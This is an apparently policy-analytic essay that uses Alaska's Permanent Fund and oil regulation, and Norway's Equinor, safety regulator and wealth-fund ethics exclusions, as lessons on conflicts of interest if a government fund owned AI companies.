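| 2026 | $1,200 | Legislature; includes $200 of energy relief |

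### The yearly contest between dividends and services

By 2016 low oil prices had left Alaska with a multibillion-dollar deficit. In May the legislature followed the formula as usual and approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. In June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that to $695.65 million. Legislators met in July but did not vote to override him, and residents received about half of what they had expected. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was "by far" his hardest decision as governor, and that without it there might be no future dividends.

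State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to set up an automatic transfer to residents that needed no yearly vote and that a governor could not veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose, because its drafters wanted legislators and governors to stay in control of spending. The amendment made an exception for oil money deposited in the fund, but the judges found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant the exception to cover income from the fund. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

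In Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, the losing side complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that requires dividend payments. Both have ignored it every year since. The legislature wrote the 2017 dividend into its budget (Hughes, 2017, *PFD amount announced*) and has treated the dividend as a budget item ever since. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to pay full dividends and to refund what residents had lost. In 2019 he vetoed more than $400 million of spending on the state university and other services, then restored part of it after a public outcry. That year's dividend was $1,606, well below what the formula would have given.

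Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, so a larger dividend usually means less spending on services or a withdrawal from savings. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 per person, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The legislature chose $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation. It still cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education and health, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Scaled in proportion, the governor's dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than those two departments combined and roughly 70% of the year's draw from the Permanent Fund.

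Since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. They did so again in 2026, when nearly 600,000 residents were eligible for payment (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). That August the columnist Larry Persily criticized candidates who promise big dividends (*PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, 2026). Keithley (2026) defended the dividend in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, arguing that cutting it to pay for government falls hardest on middle- and lower-income families, who have little other investment income. Nationally, the richest fifth of households received about $10,200 each from investments and property in 2024, and the middle fifth about $1,300. Some Alaskans use the payment for essentials. Fortune (2025) described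 a mother who was waiting for her own dividend and her two sons' to pay a $2,600 bill.

Voters defend a payment of this size, and politicians compete to raise it. But their disputes have been about schools, the university and the size of the state's savings, and hardly about oil inspections. The fund owns assets around the world, so weaker rules for Alaskan pipelines would add very little to its value. Dividends still depend partly on oil through the rest of the state budget. Legislators approved the record dividend of 2022 when high oil prices had given the state a surplus. An oil company could truthfully tell residents that higher production would leave more money for dividends, though the effect on any one payment would be hard to see.

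### Political pressure on the fund's managers

The governor appoints all six of the fund's trustees, two of them from the cabinet. In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to dismiss the chief executive, Angela Rodell, a few months after the fund had reported a return of almost 30% for the year. Rodell said it was political retribution for opposing withdrawals above the 5% limit while Governor Dunleavy wanted a larger dividend. A legislative committee hired a law firm to investigate the dismissal. The firm found no evidence that the governor had ordered it, and concluded that the trustees had the legal power to dismiss her.

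Emails leaked in 2024 showed that the fund's staff were worried about the board's vice chair, Ellie Rubenstein, an investor whom Dunleavy had appointed. They wrote that she had arranged meetings between them and investment managers with whom she had business or family ties. Rubenstein denied wrongdoing. The emails do not show that the fund lost money, but they illustrate how a trustee can pressure staff without casting a vote.

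Neither dispute concerned oil safety, but the same kind of pressure could reach the managers of a fund that owned AI companies, who might have shareholder votes in them. Alaska also does little to keep its investors and its regulators apart. Jason Brune, who chaired the board in January 2026, had run the Department of Environmental Conservation, the state's oil spill regulator, until 2023. That career path creates only a small conflict of interest when the fund's portfolio is spread over thousands of assets. If a fund held only AI companies, a former AI regulator who chaired its board would be in charge of shares whose value had depended on his own decisions.

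### State oversight before the Exxon Valdez

An 800-mile pipeline carries oil from Prudhoe Bay to tankers at the port of Valdez. In 1972 the state considered two ways of controlling the planned pipeline. Governor William Egan wanted the state to build and own it, but his bill failed. The legislature instead passed Senator Chancy Croft's law, which would have let the state lease out the land under the pipeline and set charges for its use. Supporters saw the law as a way to regulate the industry. The oil companies sued and threatened to hold up construction. In late 1973 the legislature repealed Croft's law, and in return the companies dropped their lawsuits and agreed to a higher production tax and a new property tax. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission wrote that the state had in many respects gone "from regulator to tax collector".

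This is the clearest case in Alaska's history of a government giving up regulatory power in exchange for money. It happened three years before voters created the Permanent Fund and nine years before the first dividend. Egan had other reasons to settle, including his view that Croft's law was probably unconstitutional.

The legislature tried again in 1976 with a law that gave the state wide powers over tankers. Shippers had to pay a "risk charge" that funded state inspectors and was lower for ships with safer equipment. Chevron and seven other companies sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate tankers. By 1979 a federal court had struck down the main provisions, and the inspectors had lost their funding. Persily's budget history for the Alaska Oil Spill Commission covers the period that followed.

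| Fiscal year | Tanker and terminal safety programme | Whole environment department |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $366,300 | $4.7 million |
| 1979 | $991,000 | $6.2 million |
| 1980 | $250,000 | $6.0 million |
| 1981 | None | $7.8 million |
| 1989 | None | $21.0 million |

Both chambers of the legislature at first proposed no funding for the programme for 1980. The department's commissioner, Ernst Mueller, warned the governor that without money it would not respond to an oil spill of any size. Legislators settled on $250,000. The next year the department moved the programme's staff into its regional and central offices, and a new spill law provided $542,000 for staff and equipment and $1 million for a response fund. The state kept spending on oil safety, but the work no longer had a separate budget to protect it, and other tasks crowded it out.

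Until about 1981 state inspectors boarded almost every tanker at Valdez. After that, the regional office spent more of its time on hazardous waste and on approving sewers for new housing. When oil prices collapsed in 1986, state revenue fell and the governor froze the department's budget, and for much of fiscal year 1988 its staff worked four-day weeks. To support its next budget request, the department told the governor that it had "no program or capacity to inspect major oil facilities, barges or tankers". It asked for ten people to rebuild its oil pollution work, and the governor cut the request to five. The legislature's budget for that year, in which the Exxon Valdez ran aground, also told senior managers to work with industry and not to go to court unnecessarily.

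State officials had expected trouble. Alyeska, the consortium of oil companies that ran the pipeline, was supposed to keep spill equipment ready at Valdez. In December 1977 a state official checked 170 pieces of it and found 137 broken or missing. In May 1984 Dan Lawn, the head of the department's Valdez office, reported that Alyeska was cutting staff and maintenance. He told his superiors that the state's own cuts had signalled to Alyeska that the state had lost interest, and that they could keep neglecting routine monitoring only if they did not care about a catastrophe. Alyeska told state inspectors that they might need a warrant to enter the terminal.

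On March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez left the tanker lanes to avoid ice, hit a reef and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil, which spread along more than 1,200 miles of coast. Under 1977 rules, a tanker that met ice was supposed to stay in its lane and slow down. According to the commission's chairman, Walter Parker, shippers had broken those rules for years, mainly to save time.

### How much of the neglect came from oil money

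The commission wrote that Alyeska's public assurances and the sense of well-being that oil money brought to Alaskans had encouraged "an atmosphere of laxity" in state oversight. At the time, 85% of the state's revenue came from oil.

The state also had a more direct reason to want cheap transport. Its royalties and taxes depended on the value of the oil at the well, which companies calculated by subtracting the cost of the pipeline and other overheads from the sale price. Spending on a safer pipeline therefore reduced the state's income as well as the companies'. The state fought Alyeska for nine years over wasteful construction costs, and a settlement in 1986 cut the pipeline's charges by about half. The commission never said that officials were lenient on safety to keep costs low, so there is no evidence that anyone acted on this motive.

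The legislature ended the tanker safety programme as a separate item in 1980, two years before any resident received a dividend, so nobody cut it to protect the payments. Lack of money is also a poor explanation, at least at first. Oil prices more than doubled between the spring of 1979 and the spring of 1980, and the state could easily have replaced the lost risk charges from its general budget. Legislators were much less willing to have tankers inspected once the state, rather than shippers, had to pay.

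The U.S. Coast Guard, the federal agency that shared oversight with the state, provides the best evidence against blaming oil money. It drew its budget from Congress, paid no dividends and depended very little on Alaskan oil. Yet it also cut staff at Valdez, approved smaller tanker crews and stopped enforcing the rules on ice. The commission blamed budget cuts and twelve years without a major accident, and concluded that "enforcement zeal declined" in both government and industry before the spill. A regulator with almost no stake in the oil became lax in the same port and the same decade, so the state's stake cannot be the whole explanation.

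The two declines were connected, however. According to the commission, the Coast Guard's inspections got worse when the court ruling forced state inspectors off the tankers. The commission thought each agency had kept the other alert. Oil revenue probably made the state's neglect easier to tolerate, but the court ruling and the long run without an accident explain at least as much of it. Dependence on oil also did harm even without bad motives, because the regulator's budget fell when the oil price fell.

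### The Prudhoe Bay leaks of 2006

On March 2, 2006, a worker at Prudhoe Bay found crude oil leaking from a pipeline operated by BP. About 200,000 gallons had escaped through a small hole caused by corrosion. It was the largest oil spill on the North Slope. BP had last sent an inspection device through the pipeline in 1998. In August it found a smaller leak in another pipeline and shut down part of the field. Members of Congress and consultants hired by BP both blamed pressure to cut costs, which had limited the company's work on corrosion.

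Government oversight of these pipes was limited. Federal safety rules exempted low-pressure oil lines in remote areas. State rules required leak-detection equipment, and in 2002 the environment department had ordered BP to improve it, but the state relied largely on the company's own reports about corrosion inside the pipes. Because both federal and state oversight had gaps, as at Valdez, the leaks are weak evidence about the effect of the state's royalty.

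A public stake in oil can give a state grounds to recover lost income after an accident. When a pipeline leak led to a shutdown, Alaska lost royalties and taxes, and Governor Frank Murkowski froze state hiring within days. The state later sued BP for the lost income, and in 2012 BP agreed to pay it about $255 million, compared with the $20 million that BP's federal criminal case had cost the company in 2007. A state that loses money when a pipeline fails has a good reason to insist on maintenance, and the prospect of such a large claim gives the operator a good reason to carry it out. But Alaska's royalty had given the state the same reason for decades before the leak, and this had not led officials to check the pipes.

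### Stricter spill laws and higher oil taxes

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Alaska became a much stricter regulator, even though its residents received yearly dividends. The legislature added a five-cent surcharge to each barrel of oil to pay for spill response. A 1990 state law required the operators of large tankers to have enough equipment to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels, more than the Exxon Valdez spilled, within 72 hours. That same year, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which phased out single-hulled tankers, required tugs to escort loaded tankers through Prince William Sound, and set up citizens' councils to monitor the oil terminals. The industry pays for the councils but does not control them. The commission had recommended a similar council at the state level, with the power to demand documents and inspect facilities.

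A visible disaster was therefore enough to overcome any reluctance to regulate that oil revenue had produced. This is less reassuring for AI than for oil, because a terrible spill can still leave time to improve the rules, while the first serious AI accident might be much worse. The new system also still depended on oil production for funding. Its surcharge on each barrel brings in less as production declines, and in 2015 the legislature had to add a charge on refined fuel to keep the spill programme going.

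Alaskans were also willing to take more money from the oil companies. In August 2006 the legislature replaced the old production tax with a 22.5% tax on net profits. In November 2007, under Governor Sarah Palin, it raised the rate to 25%, with a surcharge that rose with profits. Residents received dividends of $1,107 and $1,654 in those two years. The legislature passed both increases despite the companies' warnings that higher taxes would reduce investment. Federal prosecutors later showed that VECO, an oil services company, had bribed legislators during the 2006 debate to keep the tax low. That influence came from private money and did not depend on the public having a stake in oil. The legislature cut the tax again in 2013, and voters narrowly upheld the cut in 2014.

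The tax rises show that people who receive money from an industry will not always side with it. They are poor evidence about safety, though, because a government that cares too much about revenue would also raise taxes. A profits tax also shifts more of the cost of safety to the state, since companies deduct what they spend on it. At a 25% rate, a $100 million pipeline repair reduces the company's tax bill by up to $25 million. The 2007 law partly addressed this by refusing deductions for repairs after an unscheduled shutdown, so that the public would not subsidise neglected maintenance.

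### Why an AI fund would lack Alaska's protection

In 1989 Alaska depended on oil, and a decision that stopped the tankers would have stopped most of its income. Today it depends mainly on a fund invested in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. People who cite Alaska as proof that a dividend is harmless, or that it corrupts regulators, often fail to distinguish these two situations. The argument that the state regulated oil laxly is based on the years of oil dependence, when the fund was young and paid for little besides dividends, but the large, steady payout that AI proposals use as a model comes from the diversified fund.

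Diversification protects a regulator because it makes any one industry a small part of the payout. Suppose a safety rule permanently reduces the value of an industry by 10%. If a fund the size of Alaska's had 5% of its money in that industry, it would lose about $460 million, and its yearly draw would eventually fall by $23 million. That is $38 for each of 600,000 residents, even if they received the whole draw in cash. If the fund held only that industry, it would lose $9.2 billion, and under the same payout rule the draw would eventually fall by $460 million, or $766 per resident. Averaging the fund's value over five years would limit the first year's loss in the second case to about $153 per resident, but it would not reduce the eventual yearly loss.

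The fund also protects the rest of the budget, because its value does not closely follow the oil price. Alaska uses it to steady state finances when oil income drops, as Schena (2026) notes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. After the price collapse that led to Walker's veto, the state could turn to a fund that still held tens of billions of dollars in other assets. A fund that held only AI companies would lose value when AI tax revenue fell. A government facing both losses would find it especially hard to support a regulator who wanted to slow the industry further.

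Alaska got its protection fairly easily because oil royalties arrive as cash, which the fund's managers could invest in anything. A fund that receives AI shares has to sell them to diversify, which means giving up their votes and any later gains. If it sold a tenth of its remaining AI shares every year, it would still hold almost half of the original shares after seven years. Meanwhile, each sale would give the government another reason to want a high share price and to delay bad news about a model until the sale was over.

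Even a broad fund is more exposed to AI regulation than Alaska's fund is to oil regulation. AI and chip companies already make up a large part of the value of world stock markets, and therefore of an ordinary global portfolio. If AI companies came to earn as much of the world's profits as supporters of a public fund expect, no large investor could avoid depending on them.

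## Norway's oil industry: a state owner with a separate safety regulator

The Norwegian state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor (called Statoil until 2018), whereas Alaska only taxes oil companies and collects royalties from them. That is a larger share than Senator Sanders wants the United States to own of each large AI company. Equinor is responsible for more than 70% of petroleum activity in Norway, according to the country's Office of the Auditor General (2019). Norway has kept the company separate from its regulator since 1972, so its record is a long test of a separation rule.

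### How Norway separated the roles

In 1972 Norway's parliament created a national oil company, Statoil, to look after the state's financial interests. Parliament also created the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate to advise the government on technical matters and check that oil companies met their obligations. Parliament and the government, working through a ministry, kept control of policy. Havtil, the current safety regulator, writes in its history that politicians wanted a clear division of responsibilities.

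The arrangement was messier in practice. Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, describe how Statoil's first chief executive, the Labour politician Arve Johnsen, used his political influence to win the company special advantages in licensing. Personal connections between Statoil's leaders and politicians continued to affect policy long after he left. Thurber and Istad attribute much of Norway's success to an experienced civil service and to the rivalry between socialist and conservative parties, which helped correct the worst problems as they appeared.

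After oil prices rose in 1979 and 1980, it seemed Statoil might grow to a quarter of the Norwegian economy. The government therefore moved part of Statoil's producing assets into a separate state holding that pays its income directly to the Treasury, according to the trade magazine World Oil (2016). This holding, the State's Direct Financial Interest, dates from 1985. Since then, the state has owned stakes in both the oil fields and the company that runs most of them. The money goes into Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

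In 2001 the state sold some of its Statoil shares on the stock market. The company's managers had wanted a more independent structure since the late 1980s so that Statoil could compete abroad. Until the sale, Statoil had also managed the state's direct holdings, but it could hardly continue once it had private shareholders to serve. The government gave that job to Petoro, a new company that the state owns outright and that operates no fields.

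The Directorate still regulated both safety and production, much as a single American offshore agency did until 2010. At the end of 2002 the government decided to split it, and the Petroleum Safety Authority (renamed Havtil in 2024) opened on 1 January 2004. The government was reorganising its inspectorates so that none would have to pursue conflicting aims. The split gave the Directorate's safety division its own agency and head, but it was a smaller change than it sounds, because the division already answered to the labour ministry while the rest of the Directorate answered to the petroleum ministry.

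### The Alexander Kielland disaster

On 27 March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers at the Ekofisk oil field, lost one of its five legs in rough seas and capsized. Of the 212 people on board, 123 died. Three years earlier, oil had blown out of a well on the Bravo platform in the same field. Nobody died, but according to Havtil, investigators found that a lack of expertise was one of the direct causes.

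Both accidents revealed serious gaps in oversight, but they are not evidence that the regulator favoured Statoil, because a private American company, Phillips Petroleum, operated Ekofisk. At first the authorities treated floating platforms as a kind of ship, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority supervised them. Other agencies separately checked the helicopter decks, navigation signals and collection of weather data.

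A new petroleum law put the Directorate in charge of coordinating this work from 1985. Many of the other agencies lost their independent powers offshore and became its technical advisers, though the pollution, health and radiation authorities kept their powers. Havtil's *Turning point for safety work* credits the reform with dividing responsibility more clearly among the agencies, and between them and the industry. Like Alaska after the Exxon Valdez spill, Norway tightened its rules after a disaster even though the state earned a great deal from oil. Some doubts about the disaster persisted, and in June 2019 parliament asked the Office of the Auditor General to investigate, among other things, whether the original inquiry had adequately examined who was liable.

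### Statoil's repeated accidents

The Safety Authority was less than a year old when gas blew out of a well at Snorre A, a Statoil platform, in November 2004. Over the next twelve years it investigated another four serious incidents at facilities that Statoil operated.

| Incident | The Safety Authority's response |
|---|---|
| Snorre A, gas blowout, 2004 | Ordered Statoil to find the reasons for its breaches of the rules |
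| Gullfaks C, loss of well control, May 2010 | Ordered an independent assessment of why earlier improvements, including those made after Snorre A, had failed |
| Gullfaks B, gas leak, December 2010 | Sent an open letter to a senior executive |
| Heimdal, gas leak, May 2012 | Ordered Statoil to explain why its improvements had not worked at Heimdal |
| Songa Endurance, loss of well control, October 2016 | Ordered Statoil to explain why its improvements had not worked on the Troll field |

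The regulator found serious deficiencies in how Statoil had planned the well at Gullfaks C. The company was still failing to involve the right specialists in its risk analysis, although the regulator had ordered it to improve this after Snorre A. In July 2012, two months after a leak at Heimdal, the regulator declared the Gullfaks order fulfilled on the basis of meetings in which Statoil presented its improvements.

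The regulator closed the Heimdal orders even faster, after four months, because Statoil reported that its measures had been effective throughout the organisation. In January 2014 the regulator told the police that Statoil's breaches could justify a criminal penalty. It withdrew that opinion when prosecutors said the information it had provided would make a weak case, and the police dropped the matter in May. Inspectors who visited Gullfaks C in 2015 again found serious deficiencies in its drilling operations.

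The accident on the Songa Endurance, a rig drilling for Statoil, could have been far worse. Gas and fluid rushed up the well and drove seawater more than 50 metres up the derrick. The crew closed the well within about a minute, but stabilising it took 11 days. Statoil's own investigators linked the choice of safety barriers in the well partly to a stronger focus on cost. The regulator blamed poor planning, poor handling of changes and a lack of expertise. It had found at least one of these faults in each of the four earlier cases.

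The regulator told the auditors that such causes are typical of well accidents, that Statoil had learned from all of these incidents, and that the vast majority of well operations go smoothly. These are fair points, and a company that runs most of an industry will also have most of its accidents. But the regulator had ordered Statoil three times to explain why its last improvements had failed, so it had reason to check the next ones itself.

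The Safety Authority investigated each accident and criticised Statoil in writing, and at Heimdal it also criticised Statoil's management. It does not seem to have been trying to hide the faults of a state-controlled company. But it was much weaker at deciding afterwards whether Statoil had kept its promises.

### The Auditor General's criticism

The Office of the Auditor General examined the Safety Authority's work from 2013 to 2017 and concluded that, in the cases it studied, the regulator had only a limited effect on how companies handled safety. It called this "serious", the second-highest of its four grades of criticism.

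| The Safety Authority's work, 2013–2017 | Total |
|---|---|
| Audits and inspections | 582 |
| Breaches found | 1,268 |
| Orders | 25 |
| Suspensions of operations | 1 |
| Coercive fines | 0 |
| Cases reported to the police | 0 |

The regulator issued one order for about every 50 breaches. It normally closed a case when the company explained in writing what it had done or planned to do. The auditors found that companies sometimes reported a breach as fixed when it was not, and that the regulator often failed to check.

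The Safety Authority argued that its aim was improvement, not punishment, and that companies took its orders very seriously. One of its penalties was too small to matter, because the law capped it at 15 times the base amount of the public pension system, or about 1.5 million kroner in 2018. By comparison, the Songa Endurance accident had cost Statoil about 132 million kroner by the time of the company's own report. But the Authority had never used its power to impose coercive fines, which put financial pressure on a company until it obeys an order.

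The regulator was just as reluctant to involve prosecutors. Prosecutors had issued about 60 fines for offences on the Norwegian shelf since 1986, none of them in a case that the regulator had reported. At a meeting in 2014, the regulator said it would begin reporting cases, but four years later it still had not. It explained that the police were usually already working on serious cases.

The Safety Authority could not impose the most severe measures itself. Only the government could revoke a licence, and only the petroleum ministry, which also managed the state's shares in Equinor at the time, could replace the operator of a field. To remove Equinor from a field on safety grounds, the Safety Authority would have had to ask the labour ministry to persuade the petroleum ministry. The Safety Authority did not try to use either measure against any company during those five years. The regulator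 was therefore fairly separate from the owner in routine inspections, but much less so in the decisions that would have cost the state the most.

The labour minister, Anniken Hauglie, replied that the auditors had picked unusually demanding projects that were not typical of the regulator's work. The auditors answered that they had chosen facilities in special need of attention, which the regulator had followed more closely than most. Both points are reasonable, because the cases show how the regulator handled its hardest problems but are weak evidence of its average performance.

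The wider safety record was better. Norway had had no major offshore accident since 1985, and the number of incidents that companies reported fell from 758 in 2011 to 497 in 2017. Some trade unions said that companies downgraded incidents or failed to report them, so part of the fall may reflect poorer reporting. The labour ministry could not easily judge this, because it measured the regulator's effect mainly by asking the companies for feedback.

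The regulator largely accepted the criticism. Its director general, Anne Myhrvold, called the finding about the regulator's limited effect "tough to read" in Havtil's *Honestly speaking*. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Annual Report 2019* described the audit as a yardstick for many of that year's activities.

### Whether Equinor received gentler treatment

The audit included facilities that other companies ran, which allows a rough comparison. The Italian company Eni operated Goliat, an oil platform in the Barents Sea. From 2012 to 2017 the regulator repeatedly found breaches there, including poor control of equipment that could ignite gas. It still let Eni start production in January 2016, subject to conditions, and did not check whether Eni met them. It did not order a halt to production until autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system. The platform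 was already shut for maintenance, so the order barred Eni from restarting it.

Something similar happened at Equinor's Mongstad refinery. The regulator knew that the plant had recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 it audited the plant's management system without inspecting the equipment, and the plant had a serious gas leak later that year.

The regulator checked Shell's gas plant at Nyhamna 11 times between 2011 and 2016 but issued only one order, about chemical health risks. It found several breaches in 2015 but did not consider them serious enough for another order. When building materials kept falling during an expansion of the plant, it investigated and found no breach.

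The only suspension in five years fell on Eni, not Equinor, and this is the one fact that points to favouritism. The record of Eni's Goliat field may explain it, since the regulator had found about 45 breaches there in 16 checks, compared with 22 in seven checks at Equinor's Heimdal. Trade unions said that Equinor did not respect the regulator and sometimes disputed its findings instead of fixing the problem. This may reflect confidence in its political position, but a private company with 70% of the industry might behave the same way. Overall, the Safety Authority seems to have trusted all of these companies too much.

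Equal treatment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Norwegian state has a large financial interest in every oil producer. It taxes their profits from production at 78%. When a safety order costs a private operator 100 kroner of profit, the state loses 78 kroner in tax. When the order costs Equinor 100 kroner, the state loses the same tax plus 67% of the remaining 22 kroner, so ownership adds only about 15 kroner to its loss. The state also had an ownership interest in Goliat, because Equinor was Eni's partner there.

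An American stake in AI companies would change the government's financial interest much more than Norway's stake in oil does. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so the government loses 21 cents when a company's profit falls by a dollar. With a 50% stake, it would lose about 60 cents. The Norwegian comparison cannot show how a regulator would respond to a change of that size.

If oil revenue made Norway's regulator lenient, the regulator would probably be lenient towards every producer, which is roughly what the auditors described. But it also had another reason to trust companies. The Norwegian Government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, a policy paper on health, safety and the environment, argues that companies find better and more innovative solutions when they make the detailed decisions. Regulators who know less than the companies they supervise may adopt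 this approach whether or not their government earns anything from the industry. The audit cannot separate the two explanations, because Norway has no large offshore industry that earns the state little.

### Whether separation works in other countries

Norway's success led development agencies to consider recommending its division of roles to other oil producers. In *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) studied ten oil-producing countries, some that divided these roles among separate bodies and some that did not. They judged each arrangement by how well the oil sector performed, and concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating the roles. Separation had worked in countries with both capable institutions and strong political competition.

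Their explanation is that separate bodies need enough skilled people to staff them and a political system in which no leader can simply overrule them. A leader without serious rivals can often run the industry well enough through one organisation, though that arrangement may not survive a change of power. Angola, for example, built a productive oil sector with almost no formal separation. Where few people have the necessary skills, it may be better to keep all the functions in one organisation until more do.

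An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* (2010), gave Nigeria as an example of the hardest case. Political competition there was too strong for one body to control the industry, and institutions were too weak to support several. The study advised such countries to build technical and administrative skills gradually.

Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, looked at 12 cases in which the government had few experts. These countries had done better economically when they concentrated their people and money in the national oil company, partly because a state company can often set its own salaries and so attract skilled staff whom a ministry cannot afford. Concentrating power also made the company harder to hold to account. Some countries may start with one body and split it later, but this is likely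 to work only if other institutions have by then become strong enough to stand up to the company.

Five newer producers, Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda, broadly adopted the Norwegian model. In *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers*, a paper for the OECD, Hickey and Mohan (2021) found that the reforms were as likely to weaken the government's ability to manage oil as to strengthen it. Well-paid jobs at new agencies drew away many of the ministries' best staff, and governments struggled to coordinate the separate bodies. The clearest improvements came in countries that had an effective group of oil officials before the reforms.

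Doric and Dimovski (2018), in *Managing petroleum sector performance*, compared ten European countries, including Norway, Britain, Italy and Malta, and concluded that separation improves the performance of the oil sector. They also cited an estimate that countries which create a separate regulator and confine the national oil company to business raise their national income by about 10%. But they deliberately chose countries with similar political stability and institutions, and several of those countries produce little or no oil. Their result is consistent with separation helping where institutions are strong, but it cannot show what happens where they are weak.

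This debate is mostly about production and revenue. Heller and Marcel, whose economic measures drew on the 2011 study, asked whether a country produced oil efficiently, received a fair share of the income, and monitored its operators. They also assessed accountability but did not count accidents, so a country could do well on these measures while its regulator overlooked a dangerous well. The finding that one organisation can both earn money from oil and regulate it therefore does not show that it can do so safely.

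The point about skilled staff does apply to safety, and it matters for AI even in a country with strong institutions. Heller and Marcel distinguish a state's general administrative ability and the education of its people from its knowledge of a particular industry. The United States would score highly on the first two, but few of its officials have supervised AI developers. If a public AI fund and an AI safety regulator recruited from the same small group of experts, the fund could probably pay more. The regulator would then be formally independent but would have to rely on what the companies told it, as Norway's did.

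## Norway's wealth fund: excluding companies on ethical grounds

Norway saves its oil income in the Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner, or about $2.1 trillion. For two decades an independent Council on Ethics advised the fund to sell its shares in companies linked to serious abuses. Parliament suspended these exclusions in November 2025, after the finance minister warned that the Council might propose selling shares in some of the world's largest companies.

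### Who runs the fund

Four bodies share responsibility for the fund. Parliament approves the most important choices, such as keeping 70% of the money in shares. The finance ministry writes the fund's mandate and sets its benchmark index, a list of thousands of shares and bonds that the fund mostly copies. Norges Bank, the central bank, makes the investments and casts the fund's shareholder votes. The Council on Ethics examines what the fund's companies make and how they behave. The council's five members choose their cases and have their own staff, but the ministry appoints the members from the bank's nominations and sets their pay and budget.

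Ministers decide what the fund is for and what it may own, but they take no part in decisions about individual companies. The Norwegian Government calls this an arm's-length distance. About 97% of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the ministry's index, so the bank's own investment choices have mattered relatively little.

The fund invests only abroad, so it holds shares in few companies that Norway regulates, apart from foreign firms with Norwegian operations, such as Shell. A second, smaller fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, buys shares and bonds in Norway and the other Nordic countries. It was worth 417 billion kroner at the end of 2025, about 2% of the global fund's value. Norwegian agencies can inspect and penalise many of the companies it holds shares in, so the state has the same conflict of interest with them as it has with Equinor. An American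 fund that owned American AI companies would create the same conflict, but its supporters hope it would matter as much to public finances as Norway's global fund does.

Each year the state pays its net income from oil into the global fund and withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. Under the payout rule, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government puts at 3% a year. Three percent of the fund's value at the end of 2025 was about 638 billion kroner, or 114,000 kroner (roughly $11,000) for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. The government wants to withdraw much less than that in a normal year, but it still expected the fund to pay for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026. Residents receive the money as pensions and public services rather than as a citizen dividend.

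### How Norway excluded companies before November 2025

The fund's ethical guidelines set criteria for companies' products and conduct. The product criteria covered makers of tobacco, recreational cannabis, and weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. They also covered mining and power companies that relied on thermal coal for 30% or more of their income or operations, or that exceeded an absolute limit on thermal coal.

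Under the conduct criteria, the fund could exclude a company if there was an "unacceptable risk" that it contributed to serious human rights violations, abuses in war, severe environmental damage, high greenhouse gas emissions or gross corruption. A final criterion covered any other particularly serious violation of fundamental ethical norms. No criterion mentions unsafe AI, but the Council has examined cases involving digital technology, including one about violence that resulted from online hate speech and others about companies that supply surveillance tools used for serious abuses.

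Most of the difficult cases concerned companies that had helped others do harm. The Council considered how serious the abuse was and how closely the company was involved, but did not have to show that the company was legally complicit. It accepted a looser connection when the abuse was especially grave and easy to foresee. In wars, it considered how important the company's contribution was, whether it was sporadic, and whether the company had specially adapted its products for the conflict.

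A case usually began with news reports, databases or the work of campaign groups. The Council contacted the company early on for information and its account of events. In conduct cases it also had to send the company its draft recommendation for comment. It then advised the bank to exclude the company or to place it under observation, normally for four years. In 2025, for example, one company went under observation because it might be contributing to the abuse of migrant workers at Italian shipyards, according to the Council on Ethics' *Work under the various criteria*.

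The executive board of Norges Bank decided whether to exclude a company. According to the Norwegian Government's instructions to the committee that later reviewed the system, the board first had to consider whether active ownership would work better. The bank then published its decision and the Council published its recommendation. Many other investors followed the fund's decisions, so an excluded company could lose other shareholders too.

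The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* gives these results:

| Outcome, 2015–2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Excluded on the Council's recommendation | 88 |
| Placed under observation | 23 |
| Followed up through talks and votes instead | 10 |
| Exclusion later revoked | 20 |
| Excluded by the bank for coal, without the Council | 65 |

The 88 companies came from 22 countries. Almost a quarter of the decisions to exclude or observe a company concerned the conflicts in Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine. Nearly as many of the Council's recommendations concerned the treatment of workers. The Council assessed more than 1,000 cases in those years, so it recommended action in a small minority.

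The bank usually followed the Council's advice. It chose observation for seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude, and talks or shareholder votes for ten that the Council had wanted to exclude or observe. In total, 17 of about 121 decisions, or one in seven, were milder than the Council had advised. The figures leave out any recommendation that the bank rejected entirely.

The guidelines required the Council to assess companies without regard to financial or political considerations. The bank had more discretion, but anyone could compare its decision with the Council's published advice. If the bank kept investing in a large company that the Council had recommended excluding, it would have to defend that choice in public. This gave the Council influence beyond its formal powers.

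### Caterpillar, from recommendation to exclusion

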